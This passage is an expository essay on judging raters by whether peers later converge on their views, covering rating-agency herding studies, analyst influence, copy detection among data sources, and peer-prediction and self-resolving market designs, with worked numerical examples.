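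The sample contained 9,242 tranches from 1,898 deals, all issued between 1992 and May 2007. Moody's, S&P or Fitch had downgraded each tranche, or put it on a watch list for a possible downgrade, between June 2007 and July 2011. S&P rated 94% of the tranches, Moody's 87% and Fitch 56%. The researchers treated Fitch as the agency with the weakest reputation. It had about 15% of all outstanding ratings, compared with about 40% for each of the others, and earlier research had found that markets reacted less to its downgrades.

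Fitch was usually the first to downgrade. Its median time to a first downgrade, counted from the start of June 2007, was 335 days, compared with 466 for S&P and 518 for Moody's. Of the tranches that both Fitch and Moody's rated, Fitch downgraded 55% first and Moody's 38%, and the rest were ties. Fitch's lead over S&P was larger, at 64% to 22%.

To measure influence, the researchers used a Cox proportional hazards model. It estimates how likely an agency is to downgrade a tranche on a given day if it hasn't already, and how much that rate changes after a rival downgrades the same tranche. They allowed for the tranche's protection against losses, the borrowers' credit scores and interest rates, the year of issue, the agency's own earlier rating and the number of agencies rating the tranche, as well as the tendency of securities from the same issuer to fall together. The table shows the estimated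 increase in each agency's rate of downgrading after a rival had acted.

| Agency that might follow | After Moody's | After S&P | After Fitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | | 141% | 21% |
| S&P | 145% | | 68% |
| Fitch | 59% | 64% | |

Moody's and S&P responded strongly to each other and much less to Fitch. Moody's also affected Fitch far more than Fitch affected Moody's. The difference between Fitch and S&P is less clear, because by these estimates Fitch's downgrades affected S&P slightly more than S&P's affected Fitch. When the researchers also counted a rival's watch-list warnings, S&P's effect on Fitch rose to 84%, while Fitch's effect on S&P was 64%.

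These figures show when agencies downgraded, not whether they did, because each agency's model included only tranches it eventually downgraded. Egan-Jones's published hit rate has a similar weakness because it leaves out peers that never move.

Lugo and colleagues also checked whether agencies that had rated a tranche differently in June 2007 gave it the same rating four years later. When Fitch's rating had been the higher one, it later matched Moody's on 33% of tranches and S&P's on 37%. When Fitch's had been the lower one, it later matched Moody's on 20% and S&P's on 14%. The differences were smaller after controlling for tranche characteristics, but remained statistically significant.

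We can calculate a rough convergence score from these figures by counting how often a more lenient rival ended up with the same rating as each agency. Averaged over the two rivals, the score is 34% of tranches for S&P, 31% for Moody's and 17% for Fitch. After adjusting for the tranches' characteristics, Moody's is narrowly ahead of S&P, and Fitch is still last at 17%. Ranking the agencies by who downgraded first would put Fitch at the top.

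Part of Fitch's low score may come from a general drift in ratings. Among tranches that Fitch and S&P had rated equally in 2007, S&P had the higher rating four years later in 51% of cases and Fitch in 23%, so Fitch had evidently cut its ratings further. This would bring many of its higher ratings down to S&P's level and leave its lower ratings even further below, even if neither agency looked at the other's work. Drift can't explain the result for Moody's, which cut its ratings further than Fitch did. Those cuts should have made Moody's more likely than Fitch to close a gap when its own rating was the higher one, but it was less likely to do so.

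Raters who follow one another's downgrades can still end up agreeing less often, so the word "convergence" could also mislead here. Moody's and S&P agreed exactly on 75% of the tranches they both rated in June 2007. The study's estimates imply that they agreed on only about 23% four years later. Each was quick to follow the other's downgrades, but they often disagreed about how far to downgrade. A measure of later convergence tracks existing gaps, so it misses new ones that open between raters who used to agree.

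The researchers accept that they can't fully separate agencies copying one another from agencies reacting separately to the same news. But if Moody's and S&P seemed influential only because they got news earlier, they should have downgraded earlier, and in fact Fitch usually did. This argument is reasonable for Fitch but less convincing for the strong link between Moody's and S&P. Those two could have used similar methods and so reached similar conclusions at similar times. Their initial ratings were identical on 75% of shared tranches, compared with about 20% when either was paired with Fitch.

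There is little evidence on whether Fitch deserved to come last. The study cites earlier work in which Fitch's ratings of government bonds were slightly less accurate than the others', by 1–2% on the accuracy ratio, but we can't infer from this how accurate its ratings of mortgage securities were. Before the crisis, Moody's and S&P were each stricter than Fitch about as often as they were more lenient, so Fitch doesn't seem to have been unusually optimistic.

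*Rating Alignment, Rating Shopping and Reputation of Credit Rating Agencies*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, Croce, Lugo and Faff, examined 4,142 tranches issued between 2005 and 2007. Of the other two agencies, S&P had given higher ratings than Moody's before the crisis and downgraded more harshly once it began. This suggests that Moody's had been more accurate at first, but only if we trust the later ratings, which might themselves reflect copying. To settle the question, we would need to compare all three agencies' original ratings with the losses on each tranche.

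The two papers also make opposite assumptions about reputation. The earlier one assumes that agencies that fear for their reputations will judge more independently during a crisis, while the later one assumes that they will follow their rivals. Each could be right in different circumstances, since an agency might correct one embarrassingly generous rating on its own and still prefer not to be the only one to cut another. But the conflicting assumptions make it harder to treat the results as clear confirmation of reputational herding.

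The convergence score matches the agencies' market shares, with the two large agencies close together and Fitch well behind. If peers copy whoever has the best reputation, we would expect this ranking even if Fitch's original ratings were as good as the others'. Copying also means that adding a rater to a panel may not add an independent opinion. Lugo and colleagues raised a similar concern about a European proposal to make issuers hire at least one agency with a market share below 10%, warning that a small agency might simply follow the large ones.

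### Making the same mistake without copying

Shared errors can also reverse the ranking, even if no peer sees a rival's work. Bikhchandani and Sharma distinguish intentional herding, in which investors imitate others, from "spurious herding", in which they respond in the same way to the same information. For example, investors may all sell shares because interest rates have risen, without copying one another. Bikhchandani and Sharma regard spurious herding as efficient, but for our purposes it is harmless only if the shared information is right.

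The covariance of two errors that average zero is the average of their product. If the covariance between a rater's error and the later panel's error is *C*, then

distance = *V* + *W* − 2*C*,

where *W* is now the error variance of whatever the panel finally says. The more closely the rater's mistakes match the panel's, the shorter the distance.

Suppose B and the peers all take information from a property database whose mistakes have a variance of 3. B's error variance is still 4, with 3 from the database and 1 of B's own. The peers' later scores also have an error variance of 4, split the same way. The covariance is 3, so B's distance is 4 + 4 − 6 = 2. A doesn't use the database, so A's distance is 1 + 4 = 5. These are the distances from the original example with A and B swapped, even though the peers haven't copied anyone and A is still four times as accurate as B.

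Copying is a special case of the same formula. A copying weight of *c* gives B's error a covariance of *cV*<sub>B</sub> with the panel's. If A's error is unrelated to the panel's, B overtakes A when this covariance exceeds half the difference between their error variances, (4 − 1) / 2 = 1.5. A copying weight of 0.375 produces a covariance of exactly 1.5, but a faulty database might too. We can't tell from the distance alone whether copying or a faulty database is responsible.

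Raters may even have a reason to seek out the same sources. *Herd on the Street* (Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models traders who intend to sell soon and therefore care about what other informed traders will know by then. Such traders may all study the same information, even if it has nothing to do with the value of the investment. A rater whose standing depends on what colleagues think next year could be similarly tempted to study the same sources as those colleagues.

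A larger panel doesn't solve the problem. Averaging the later scores of ten peers who all use the database reduces the variance of their separate errors from 1 to 0.1 but leaves the database's mistakes unchanged. A's distance is then 1 + 3 + 0.1 = 4.1 and B's is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. A is still 3 behind, as with a single peer, so the extra peers only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

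## Telling copying from independent learning

Copying and a shared database can produce identical scores, so we need other evidence to find out why the peers moved. The economist Charles Manski named a general version of this difficulty the reflection problem. Someone who knows nothing about mirrors and sees a person and their reflection moving together can't tell which makes the other move. Raters may also move together because they are responding to the same news.

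Suppose Marta and Owen revise their scores for hundreds of houses. Each rater's revisions have a variance of 2, and the two sets have a covariance of 1. Perhaps they never read each other's reports, and each responds to shared news and private news, both with a variance of 1. Or perhaps all of Marta's news is private, with a variance of 2, and Owen adds half of each of her revisions to private news of his own with a variance of 1.5. His variance is then 0.25 × 2 + 1.5 = 2 and the covariance is 0.5 × 2 = 1, as before. The figures would also be the same if Marta copied Owen in this way. If the news is normally distributed, all three explanations fit the revisions equally well, and data on more houses won't distinguish them.

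### Which rater moves first

If Owen copies Marta, he has to do it after she has given her score. Granger tests look for this kind of delay. Chen, Matousek and colleagues (2019), in *Do rating agencies exhibit herding behaviour?*, applied them to the ratings that Moody's, S&P and Fitch gave to 35 governments. For each country and each pair of agencies, X and Y, they estimated

Y's tendency to change its rating = *a* × (X's change last month) + *b* × (Y's change last month) + chance.

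Ratings move in whole steps, so in the model this tendency is hidden and the rating changes only when the tendency crosses a threshold. If *a* is positive, Y tends to follow X. The *b* term accounts for agencies that downgrade a country several times in a row. Without it, Y could seem to follow X when it was only continuing its own series of downgrades.

When the researchers combined the data from all the countries, each agency appeared to follow the other two. But the countries differed too much for the combined results to be reliable, so the researchers also tested each country separately.

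| Pair of agencies | Countries tested | Only the first leads | Only the second leads | Each follows the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitch and Moody's | 24 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Fitch and S&P | 28 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Moody's and S&P | 23 | 2 | 11 | 3 |

Chen and colleagues expected S&P to lead most often because they considered its reputation the strongest, and it did. They also expected Fitch to be the main follower, but it led Moody's as often as it followed. Of the 150 estimates of *a*, 43 were significantly positive and none was significantly negative. Chance alone should produce about four of each, so most of these leads are probably real, though any single country's result could be due to chance.

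A real lead doesn't prove influence. Suppose a government publishes bad budget figures in March, S&P's committee meets that month and Moody's committee meets in April. If this happens regularly, S&P's changes will predict Moody's well, even if neither agency reads the other's reports. The researchers also compared only two agencies at a time, so a third could explain the pattern between them. In Portugal, S&P led both Fitch and Moody's, and Fitch led Moody's. Moody's may have followed Fitch, or both may have followed S&P at different speeds.

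Copying can also happen without a measurable lead. The equation uses only the previous month's changes, so it misses cases where Moody's copies S&P within the same month. The test also can't detect copying when an agency leaves a rating alone because its rivals have done so, since no rating changes.

Chen and colleagues tried to identify deliberate copying by comparing the periods before and after June 2007, when the financial crisis began. They reasoned that an agency unsure of its own ability would copy more once its ratings came under scrutiny, while accidental similarity would stay the same. Moody's tendency to follow S&P changed significantly in 11 of 22 countries, rising in six and falling in five. It rose in countries such as Ireland, Portugal and Cyprus, where the crisis also gave every agency a long run of bad news to react to. Moody's could have seemed to follow S&P more closely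 there just because it reacted more slowly, so the comparison doesn't separate copying from independent reactions to the same news.

### A forecast, a rival's forecast and a revision

In *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?*, Cohn and Juergens (2014) used timing more cleverly. They looked for sequences in which one stock analyst forecast a company's earnings, a rival made the next forecast, and the first analyst later revised. If the forecasts were $1.00, $1.10 and $1.03, the first analyst moved 30% of the way to the rival's forecast.

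This movement could reflect news that came out between the first two forecasts. The rival's $1.10 would already include that news, and the first analyst would include it in the revision. The less time there was between the first two forecasts, the less of this news there should be, with hardly any if the rival's came almost immediately. Cohn and Juergens therefore plotted the share of the gap closed against the number of days between those forecasts, extended the line back to zero days, and took the share closed at that point as the effect of influence.

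They applied this to 247,032 sequences of forecasts for American companies, made between 1983 and 2009. In their main version, the line started at 0.316 and rose by 0.006 a day. If the rival's forecast came 30 days after the first one, the analyst would close about half the gap, with influence accounting for 0.32 of the gap and shared news for 0.18.

In 31% of the sequences, the rival issued another forecast before the first analyst revised, so the researchers had to decide what the lack of a revision meant. They tried three ways of handling these cases.

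| Treatment of the silent analyst | Average share closed | Share due to influence | Influence as a proportion of all movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the next revision, however late | 0.396 | 0.316 | 80% |
| Count silence as no change | 0.287 | 0.216 | 75% |
| Leave the sequence out | 0.438 | 0.364 | 83% |

The results held up well when the time between forecasts was measured in minutes or when forecasts made near earnings announcements were left out. But the method deals only with news that arrives before the rival's forecast. The first analyst may also learn something between the rival's forecast and the revision, which can close the gap even if the rival had no influence.

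The example of raters A and B shows how large this effect could be. When the peers learned independently, without seeing A's reports, they still closed a third of their gap with A. They would have done so even if they and A had made their first judgements at the same moment. The three-forecast method would estimate influence at 0.33 here, although the true figure is zero.

As a check, Cohn and Juergens compared their estimate across three periods. Before the 1990s, analysts couldn't easily see one another's forecasts as they came out, so they should have influenced one another less. The estimate was 0.281 for 1983–1991 and 0.346 for 1992–2000. It fell to 0.287 after 2000, when a new rule stopped companies from giving selected analysts private information, which left analysts with less to learn from one another.

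The rise in the 1990s suggests that some of the influence is real. But the estimate was already about four fifths as high before fast access, which is surprising if it measures only influence. Slow access would not have prevented copying altogether, since half of all revisions came more than about 70 days after the analyst's previous forecast. A useful check would be whether analysts closed more of the gap when they waited longer after the rival's forecast, because independent learning should grow with the wait, while an analyst can copy straight away.

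The method can also show whom analysts follow. Estimated influence was 0.351 for analysts at the most prestigious brokerages and 0.278 for the rest. It was 0.223 for habitual optimists and 0.367 for others, so analysts seem to discount rivals they think are biased. Inexperienced analysts did not follow others more than experienced ones did, which counts against the theory that people herd to protect a reputation they haven't yet established.

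### Shared mistakes

Two students who give the same correct answers may both have studied, but if they make the same unusual mistake, one has probably copied. *Integrating Conflicting Data*, by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, uses this idea to calculate the probability that one source copied from another. The method needs estimates of how often an independent source is wrong, how many different wrong answers are possible and what share of a copier's answers are copied.

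A test on online bookshops started with an error rate of 20%, 100 possible wrong answers and a copying share of 80%. At these values, each correct answer that two shops share multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each wrong answer they share multiplies the odds by about 400, and each disagreement divides them by 5. Suppose the initial chance of copying is 20%, and two shops agree on who wrote eight out of ten books. The probability of copying is then 4% if all eight shared answers are right, and 93% if one of them is wrong.

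The factor of 400 depends on having many possible wrong answers. When inspectors can say only "sound" or "cracked", two of them will often make the same mistake independently, and the factor falls to 4.2. Some mistakes are also more common than others, such as giving an address that was correct until recently.

We need the right answers to identify the shared mistakes, but to find the right answers by voting, we need to know which votes are copies. To get around this, Dong and colleagues first estimate the probability of copying between each pair of sources, allowing for the possibility that any answer is right. They then give less weight to the votes of likely copiers, choose the answers with the most votes, and use those answers to re-estimate the probability of copying. They repeat these steps until the answers stop changing.

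Their example has five sources that list where five researchers work. One source is right about everyone, but two others copied a third source, so a simple majority vote is wrong about three of the researchers. For one of them, Halevy, two sources correctly say Google and three say the University of Washington. The first round gives a high probability of copying for the two sources that are right about Halevy (87%) and an even higher one for the three that are wrong (99%). With likely copies discounted, Google gets 1.30 votes and the university 1.24.

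Once Google counts as the right answer, the two sources that named it no longer share any mistakes. The probability that one copied the other falls to 18%, and Google's lead widens, with 1.85 votes to 1.25. The procedure is now right about four of the five researchers, and it gets the last one right after giving more weight to accurate sources. If the first round had counted every vote in full, the university would have won, and the copied mistakes would have looked like shared correct answers.

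Going back and forth doesn't fully remove the circularity. In simulations with ten independent sources and nine copiers of one of them, the method usually did about as well as it would have without the copiers. But when each independent source was wrong 90% of the time, they rarely agreed with one another, and the copied answers narrowly won even though the method had detected the copying. The method then rated the copiers as more accurate than the others and gave them more weight. The procedure therefore depends on independent sources being right often enough to outvote a copied mistake, and we can't check this when nobody knows the right answers.

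The researchers checked the bookshop results against the covers of 100 books. A majority vote gave the right list of authors for 71% of them. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%, also weighting shops by accuracy raised it to 87%, and adding partial credit for similar answers raised it to 89%. Having many apparent copiers was a poor sign of a shop's accuracy. A majority vote among the ten shops that seemed to have the most copiers was right for only 58% of the books.

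Copiers can avoid detection by copying only some of their answers. In another simulation, a group of sources tried to pass off a false answer as true against 25 others, only five of which were independent. Even 1,000 sources failed if they copied everything from one another, but six were enough when each copied half of its answers and chose the rest at random. Four were enough when they copied 80% of their answers from a source that was right about everything else.

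The method also detects two sources that have copied from the same hidden database, because they share its mistakes. This is useful, since shared errors distort the ranking of raters just as direct copying does. But it also means that a high probability of copying doesn't show who influenced whom. A source is more likely to be the copier if the answers it shares with the other source are much better or worse than the rest of its answers.

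### Copying over time

A record of past updates gives better clues about the direction of copying. In *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World*, the same three researchers estimated who had copied whom, and when, from the dates on which sources changed their answers. A source that always follows another may just be slow, so they described each source with three measures. Coverage is the share of real changes the source picks up, exactness is how reliably it avoids introducing mistakes, and freshness is how quickly it records the changes it picks up.

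Suppose a restaurant guide has a coverage of 0.4, an exactness of 0.95 and a freshness of 0.5, meaning that by a given date it has usually recorded half of the changes it will ever pick up. The chance that it has independently made a particular correct update by then is about 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.19. If it also copies 80% of a rival's recent updates, the chance that it has made the update rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.19 = 0.84, more than four times as high, so each matching update is good evidence of copying. For an excellent guide with a coverage and exactness of 0.95 and a freshness of 0.9, the chance is 0.81 without copying and 0.96 with it, so a match is very weak evidence of copying.

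Mistakes are again more revealing. A guide that adds a restaurant after it has closed looks suspicious, because someone who had checked would not have listed it. The researchers fed these clues into a hidden Markov model, which estimates whether two sources are independent at each date or one is a copier, and whether the copier is copying at that moment. The model assumes that these relationships usually last for a while, so one coincidence has little effect on the estimate.

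Researchers collected listings of 5,269 Manhattan restaurants from 12 websites, once a week for eight weeks in early 2009, and found signs of copying in 12 of the 66 pairs of sites. They couldn't confirm which sites had copied, but they had some supporting evidence. For example, FoodBuzz, a suspected copier, formatted its addresses in many different ways and had added restaurants after they closed.

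To check the results, the researchers phoned 467 restaurants that at least one site had removed, and found that 280 had closed. Allowing for copying helped only slightly here. The proportion of supposed closures that were real rose from 83% to 86%, while the proportion of real closures found fell from 88% to 87%. In simulations, where the researchers knew who had copied, the model detected more than 95% of copiers as long as the sources' coverage was above 0.2. It was less accurate when two sources had copied the same third source, and misclassified one as a copier of the other about 12% of the time.

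We can't apply any of this directly to a sustainability score because we don't know which scores are wrong, but raters' reports usually also contain facts that someone can check. If Marta gives the wrong year for a roof repair and Owen's next report has the same wrong year, he has probably used her report or the same faulty record. That is a good reason not to count his move as independent, though it doesn't show how much weight he gave her score.

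### Controlling who sees the rater's judgement

Controlling what the peers see is easier than reconstructing it afterwards. A good start is to have everyone submit a sealed judgement, recorded before they can see anyone else's. Suppose Owen would give a score of 40 on his own, but he sees Marta's 70 first and writes 55. The recorded gap between them is then 15 points instead of 30. Sealing both first scores prevents this and also stops Marta from adjusting hers toward Owen's.

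Even if the first judgements are sealed, Owen can still read Marta's report before his second survey. To measure the effect of reading it, we can choose at random which peers see the report, or for which houses they see it. With enough houses, the two groups should receive similar news and differ only in whether they saw her judgement. Any systematic difference between their later scores is then due to seeing it.

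If B gives a house 70, peers who haven't seen this (the unexposed peers) later average 50, and exposed peers average 62, the copying weight is (62 − 50) / (70 − 50) = 0.6. We can also calculate it from the slopes over many houses:

copying weight = (exposed slope − unexposed slope) / (1 − unexposed slope).

In the example with A and B, unexposed peers have a slope of 1/6 toward B. If exposed peers have a slope of 2/3, the copying weight is (2/3 − 1/6) / (5/6) = 0.6. We divide by 5/6 because learning would have closed a sixth of the gap anyway. If each group had 25 houses with one peer each, and the errors were normally distributed, the standard error of this estimate would be about 0.05. If the true copying weight were 0.2, the standard error would be about 0.10, so weak copying is harder to detect.

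We can then rank the raters using only the unexposed peers, who correctly put A first. We need the exposed peers only to measure how much they copy.

If there are too few peers to divide into groups, each of them can record a sealed second judgement before opening the report. Suppose Owen begins at 40, writes 45 after resurveying the house, then reads Marta's report, which gives a score of 70, and changes his score to 55. He has closed 5 / 30 = 1/6 of the gap by himself, and his copying weight is (55 − 45) / (70 − 45) = 0.4. Cooper and her colleagues did something similar when they rated arguments, because Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before she saw anyone else's. But Owen might have changed his score on a third look even without the report. We could test this by asking some peers for a third score without showing them anything.

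If the report includes photographs, it helps to show some peers only the score and others only the photographs. Peers who see only the score and follow it are trusting Marta's opinion, while those who see only the photographs can judge the evidence for themselves. A third group that sees neither is still needed, because the photographs came from Marta and so aren't independent of her.

The main practical danger is a leak, in which supposedly unexposed peers hear about B's opinions from colleagues. If they give those opinions a weight of 0.2, their slope rises to 1/3, and the estimated copying weight of the exposed group falls from 0.6 to 0.5. A still ranks above B, at 0.40 to 0.33, but a larger leak would reverse the order. A rater whose judgements are public has almost no unexposed peers, unless somebody collects the peers' second judgements before publication. It may also be wrong to hide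 an urgent warning from people who could act on it. The organiser can reduce this problem by delaying the report briefly instead of withholding it, but even a brief delay may be too long if the danger is immediate.

We could also bring in peers who have never judged the house and never see the rater's view. They have no first judgement to defend, so they avoid the slowness that Nordhaus found in forecasters who revise their own predictions. They also have no initial gap to close, so we can't calculate a slope, but we can still use each rater's distance to the later panel. If the new peers' error variance is 2, the distances are 1 + 2 = 3 for A and 4 + 2 = 6 for B.

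Fresh peers also need sources that the raters didn't use, because peers who relied on B's faulty property database would still put B ahead of A. If the peers instead inspected the houses themselves and made errors as large as those in the database example, but unrelated to the database, the distances would be 5 for A and 8 for B.

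## How raters respond once they know the rule

Peers who inspect the houses themselves can rank A ahead of B, but only if everyone behaves the same way after learning about the ranking. When Marta's pay or standing depends on whether her peers later come round to her view, she has a reason to think about what they will say next year as well as about the house.

### What the scores reward

Marta has found rot behind a wall and correctly believes that a house deserves a score of 70. Her peers haven't looked there and give it 40. She thinks there is a 20% chance that they will find the rot at their next survey and move to 70. Otherwise they will stay at 40. Her fee is £1,000 minus £1 times the square of the difference between her first score and their later one.

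| Marta's report | Expected fee | Slope over many such houses |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | £280 | 0.2 |
| 46 | £856 | 1 |
| 41 | £831 | 6 |
| 40 | £820 | undefined |

If she says 70, she loses £900 four times out of five. Her best report is 46, the average later score she expects, but a buyer who reads 46 would see little reason to open up the wall. Squared error still rewards her for reporting what she honestly expects, as Brier intended, but she is now predicting her peers' later scores.

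The gap-closing slope is even easier to exploit. A rater who knows which way the peers will move can raise the slope by disagreeing less, because the same move then closes a larger share of the gap. Capping the slope at 1 would remove the absurd values, but a rating of 46 would still get full marks and a rating of 70 would get 0.2.

Marta can also try to influence her peers' judgements. Sending them photographs of the rot would help everyone, but a confident press release might raise her score just as much. If the organiser scores her first judgement, she can wait until Owen has lifted the floorboards and file just before he does. Sealed judgements with a common deadline prevent this. If she has a say in who her peers are, she can nominate an admirer. Adding one peer who closes 80% of each gap to three who close 10% raises the average from 10% to 27.5%.

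If Owen competes with Marta for work, he may be tempted to stay at 40 even after he finds the rot, because moving would improve her score. Staying doesn't hurt his own score, which depends only on how his first judgement compares with other people's later ones. In a field of three or four raters, one rival who does this can distort the scores a lot. It is safer to take the later judgements from people who aren't in the ranking, and to pay them for careful work.

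### Peer prediction

Paying raters to agree with one another gives dissenters a reason to keep quiet. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed a way round this, called peer prediction. Each rater reports only what they saw. The organiser uses that report to work out how likely another rater is to give each possible report, and applies a proper scoring rule to those probabilities.

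For example, suppose 10% of bridges are cracked and each inspector's evidence is right 80% of the time. An inspector who finds signs of a crack should estimate a 38% chance that a colleague will also say "cracked", and one who finds none should estimate 22%. Paying for agreement would therefore lead the first inspector to say "sound", which matches the colleague 62% of the time. Under peer prediction, the organiser treats a report of "cracked" as a 38% forecast and a report of "sound" as a 22% forecast, and charges the inspector the forecast's squared error.

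| Inspector's report | Penalty if the colleague says "cracked" | Penalty if the colleague says "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| "Cracked" | 0.379 | 0.148 |
| "Sound" | 0.614 | 0.047 |

The inspector who sees signs of a crack now expects a penalty of 0.237 for reporting a crack and 0.265 for reporting "sound". Honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by lying as long as everyone else is honest. Honesty's advantage is small, but the organiser can multiply all the payments until it outweighs the effort of a proper inspection.

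Honesty is one equilibrium, but there are others. If every inspector says "sound" without leaving the office, each gets a penalty of 0.047, and anyone who switches to "cracked" gets 0.148. The average penalty when everyone is honest is 0.187, so the inspectors do much better if they all say "sound" without inspecting anything. Always saying "cracked" is also an equilibrium, but it carries a higher penalty of 0.379.

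The organiser also needs to know the 38% and 22% figures. The organiser could get them from past reports, but only if the inspectors wrote those reports honestly.

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a method that scores answers higher when they are more common than the respondents collectively predicted. Suppose 10% of bridges are cracked, and 40% of inspectors notice a real crack, while 10% see signs of one in a sound bridge. When a bridge is cracked, 40% will say "cracked", but on average the inspectors will have predicted about 15%. "Cracked" therefore scores well, even though most inspectors said "sound". Prelec showed that honest answers maximise the expected score even for people who think they are in the minority, as a lone correct dissenter might. However, a panel of five inspectors gives only a rough estimate of how common an answer is.

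Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, still pay raters for agreement but ask them for rankings. An inspector may doubt that a colleague will call either of two bridges cracked but still expect the colleague to agree about which is worse. The researchers prove that honest ranking is the best policy for a broad class of models, in which raters can differ in accuracy but have no reason to rank one item above another before looking. That condition may hold for anonymous essays, but it doesn't hold for companies with well-known reputations, because a rater could match her peers by ranking them by reputation. The strongest version of the result also requires that raters can't coordinate on labels, for example by all ranking the items in alphabetical order.

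### Panels that predict each other

Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for matching another group's median, can also have equilibria in which the forecasts are uninformative. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all give the same figure for pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, a forecaster who changed their answer while the other two kept theirs would lose the prize.

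The researchers solve this by including someone who always does the work. If Bob and Charlie know that such a person is taking part, and everyone believes that serious work leads to the same answer, 500 million is the only answer that remains an equilibrium. But serious forecasters often reach different answers, which is why people want to rank them.

The researchers also give a more general model, in which each forecaster gets one noisy reading of the truth and cares about both the truth and the prize. Forecasters in this model do best by reporting their reading. This result depends on the assumption that all values are equally likely beforehand, so it changes if everyone knows that houses usually score about 40.

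Suppose a surveyor gets a reading of 60 where the usual value is 40, and the two deserve equal weight, so her best guess is 50. She expects her colleagues' readings to average 50 as well. If they are honest, each will report the midpoint between their reading and 40, and their reports will average 45. To match them, she should say 45. But if they all reason this way, their reports will average 42.5, so she should go lower still. Repeating this reasoning leads everyone to say 40. If the surveyors care as much about being right as about matching, she says about 47 instead. A larger prize for matching would move her answer closer to 40.

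In Karger and colleagues' first experiment, some participants aimed to match a panel of proven forecasters. The experiment couldn't reveal this problem because the panel members' reward depended on the real outcomes and the participants couldn't influence the panel. It did suggest that matching a panel doesn't reduce effort, since these participants spent a median of 44 minutes, compared with 41 for those who aimed at the real outcomes.

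In the second experiment, the forecasters did predict one another. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen people with strong records spent two weeks forecasting American deaths from COVID-19. They made one forecast for the existing situation and one for each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Each person's bonus depended on how close their forecasts were to the other team's median. The teams didn't communicate, but they ranked the policies' effects on deaths in 2020 very similarly (rank correlation 0.83). They expected the most from a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would save more than 40,000 lives that year.

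Only the forecasts for the existing situation can be checked against what happened. The median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021, but the official counts were just under 379,000 for 2020 and nearly 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021. The teams' close agreement on policies is therefore weak evidence that they were right, since forecasters who read the same models and news reports can share the same errors. Later studies supported some of the rankings, such as the low one for contact tracing. They gave less support to the teams' ranking of the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, although they often covered milder versions of it.

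After the tournament, 19 forecasters answered an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and seven said they sometimes hadn't. Those seven estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. The most common reason, which seven people gave, was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Three people mentioned information they thought the other team lacked. These experienced forecasters presumably cared about being right, so raters with more money at stake might report numbers further from what they believe.

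The scheme is also open to collusion, because two friends on different teams could agree on their answers. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership secret, using more than two teams, or comparing each forecaster with randomly chosen members of the other teams.

### A later forecaster who knows more

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) comes closest to a formal theory of scoring by later convergence. Forecasters report probabilities one after another, each seeing the earlier reports. After each report, the market closes with a fixed probability. When it closes, the organiser pays all but a few of the forecasters according to how well they predicted the final report.

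If a forecaster reports *r* and the final report is *q*, the payment is the negative cross-entropy,

*q* ln *r* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *r*),

plus whatever fixed fee the organiser adds. The final forecaster stands in for the truth because they have access to more information than the people before them.

The researchers present the market as incentive-compatible: a forecaster who expects everyone else to be honest does best by being honest too. If the final forecaster knows everything Marta knows, and perhaps more, then Marta's best prediction of the final report is her own current probability. Suppose she thinks a house is 70% likely to have rot. The final report might be 95% or 10%, but she should expect it to average 70%. Her payment is a straight-line function of the final report, *q*, so only this average matters, and her expected payment is highest when she says 70%. She expects −0.61 if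 she says 70%, compared with −0.69 if she says 50% and −0.76 if she says 90%.

The −0.76 applies only if her report doesn't influence the final one. But the later forecasters learn about her evidence from her report, so she might gain by exaggerating. The next table shows what happens if she says 90% and the final forecaster believes her and combines her report with independent evidence about the house.

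| Accuracy of the final forecaster's own evidence | Marta's expected payment for saying 70% | For saying 90% |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | −0.61 | −0.33 |
| 90% | −0.61 | −0.50 |
| 99% | −0.61 | −0.72 |
| Certain | −0.61 | −0.76 |

In this example, Marta gains by exaggerating unless the final forecaster's own evidence is at least about 96% accurate. Even if the final forecaster has seen all the earlier reports, they also need strong evidence of their own, or there must have been enough independent evidence in the reports between Marta's and theirs. If the market has a 10% chance of closing after each report, an average of nine more reports will follow Marta's, but hers has a 10% chance of being the last. This is presumably why the organiser doesn't pay everyone by the final report.

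Scoring raters by their squared distance from the later panel also rewards the best prediction of the panel's judgement. When Marta found the rot, her peers were unlikely to learn what she knew, so her best prediction of their later score was far below her honest opinion. Scoring her against an independent survey would also reward her honest opinion if the survey's errors averaged zero given everything she knew. Her peers' later score did not meet that condition, because she knew they would probably miss the rot.

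This makes it harder to design a good ranking. Hiding Marta's report from her peers stops them from raising her score by copying her, but it also stops them from learning about the rot from her, which gives her a reason to tone down what she says. One compromise is to tell them where to look but not what she concluded. They would then be more likely to find the rot, and could still judge for themselves how serious it is.

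*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, is sceptical of the seemingly simpler option of running an ordinary prediction market and settling the bets at the closing price. It describes a market on whether scientific results would replicate, which predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. The replications took so long that the organisers settled the market at its final prices. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the replications, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how a market would perform if everyone knew it would settle on its own price. The review likens such a market to a bubble with no underlying value, since traders have only one another's future bids to go on. It classes Srinivasan and colleagues' design as a form of sequential peer prediction, despite the name.

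### Occasional checks against the truth

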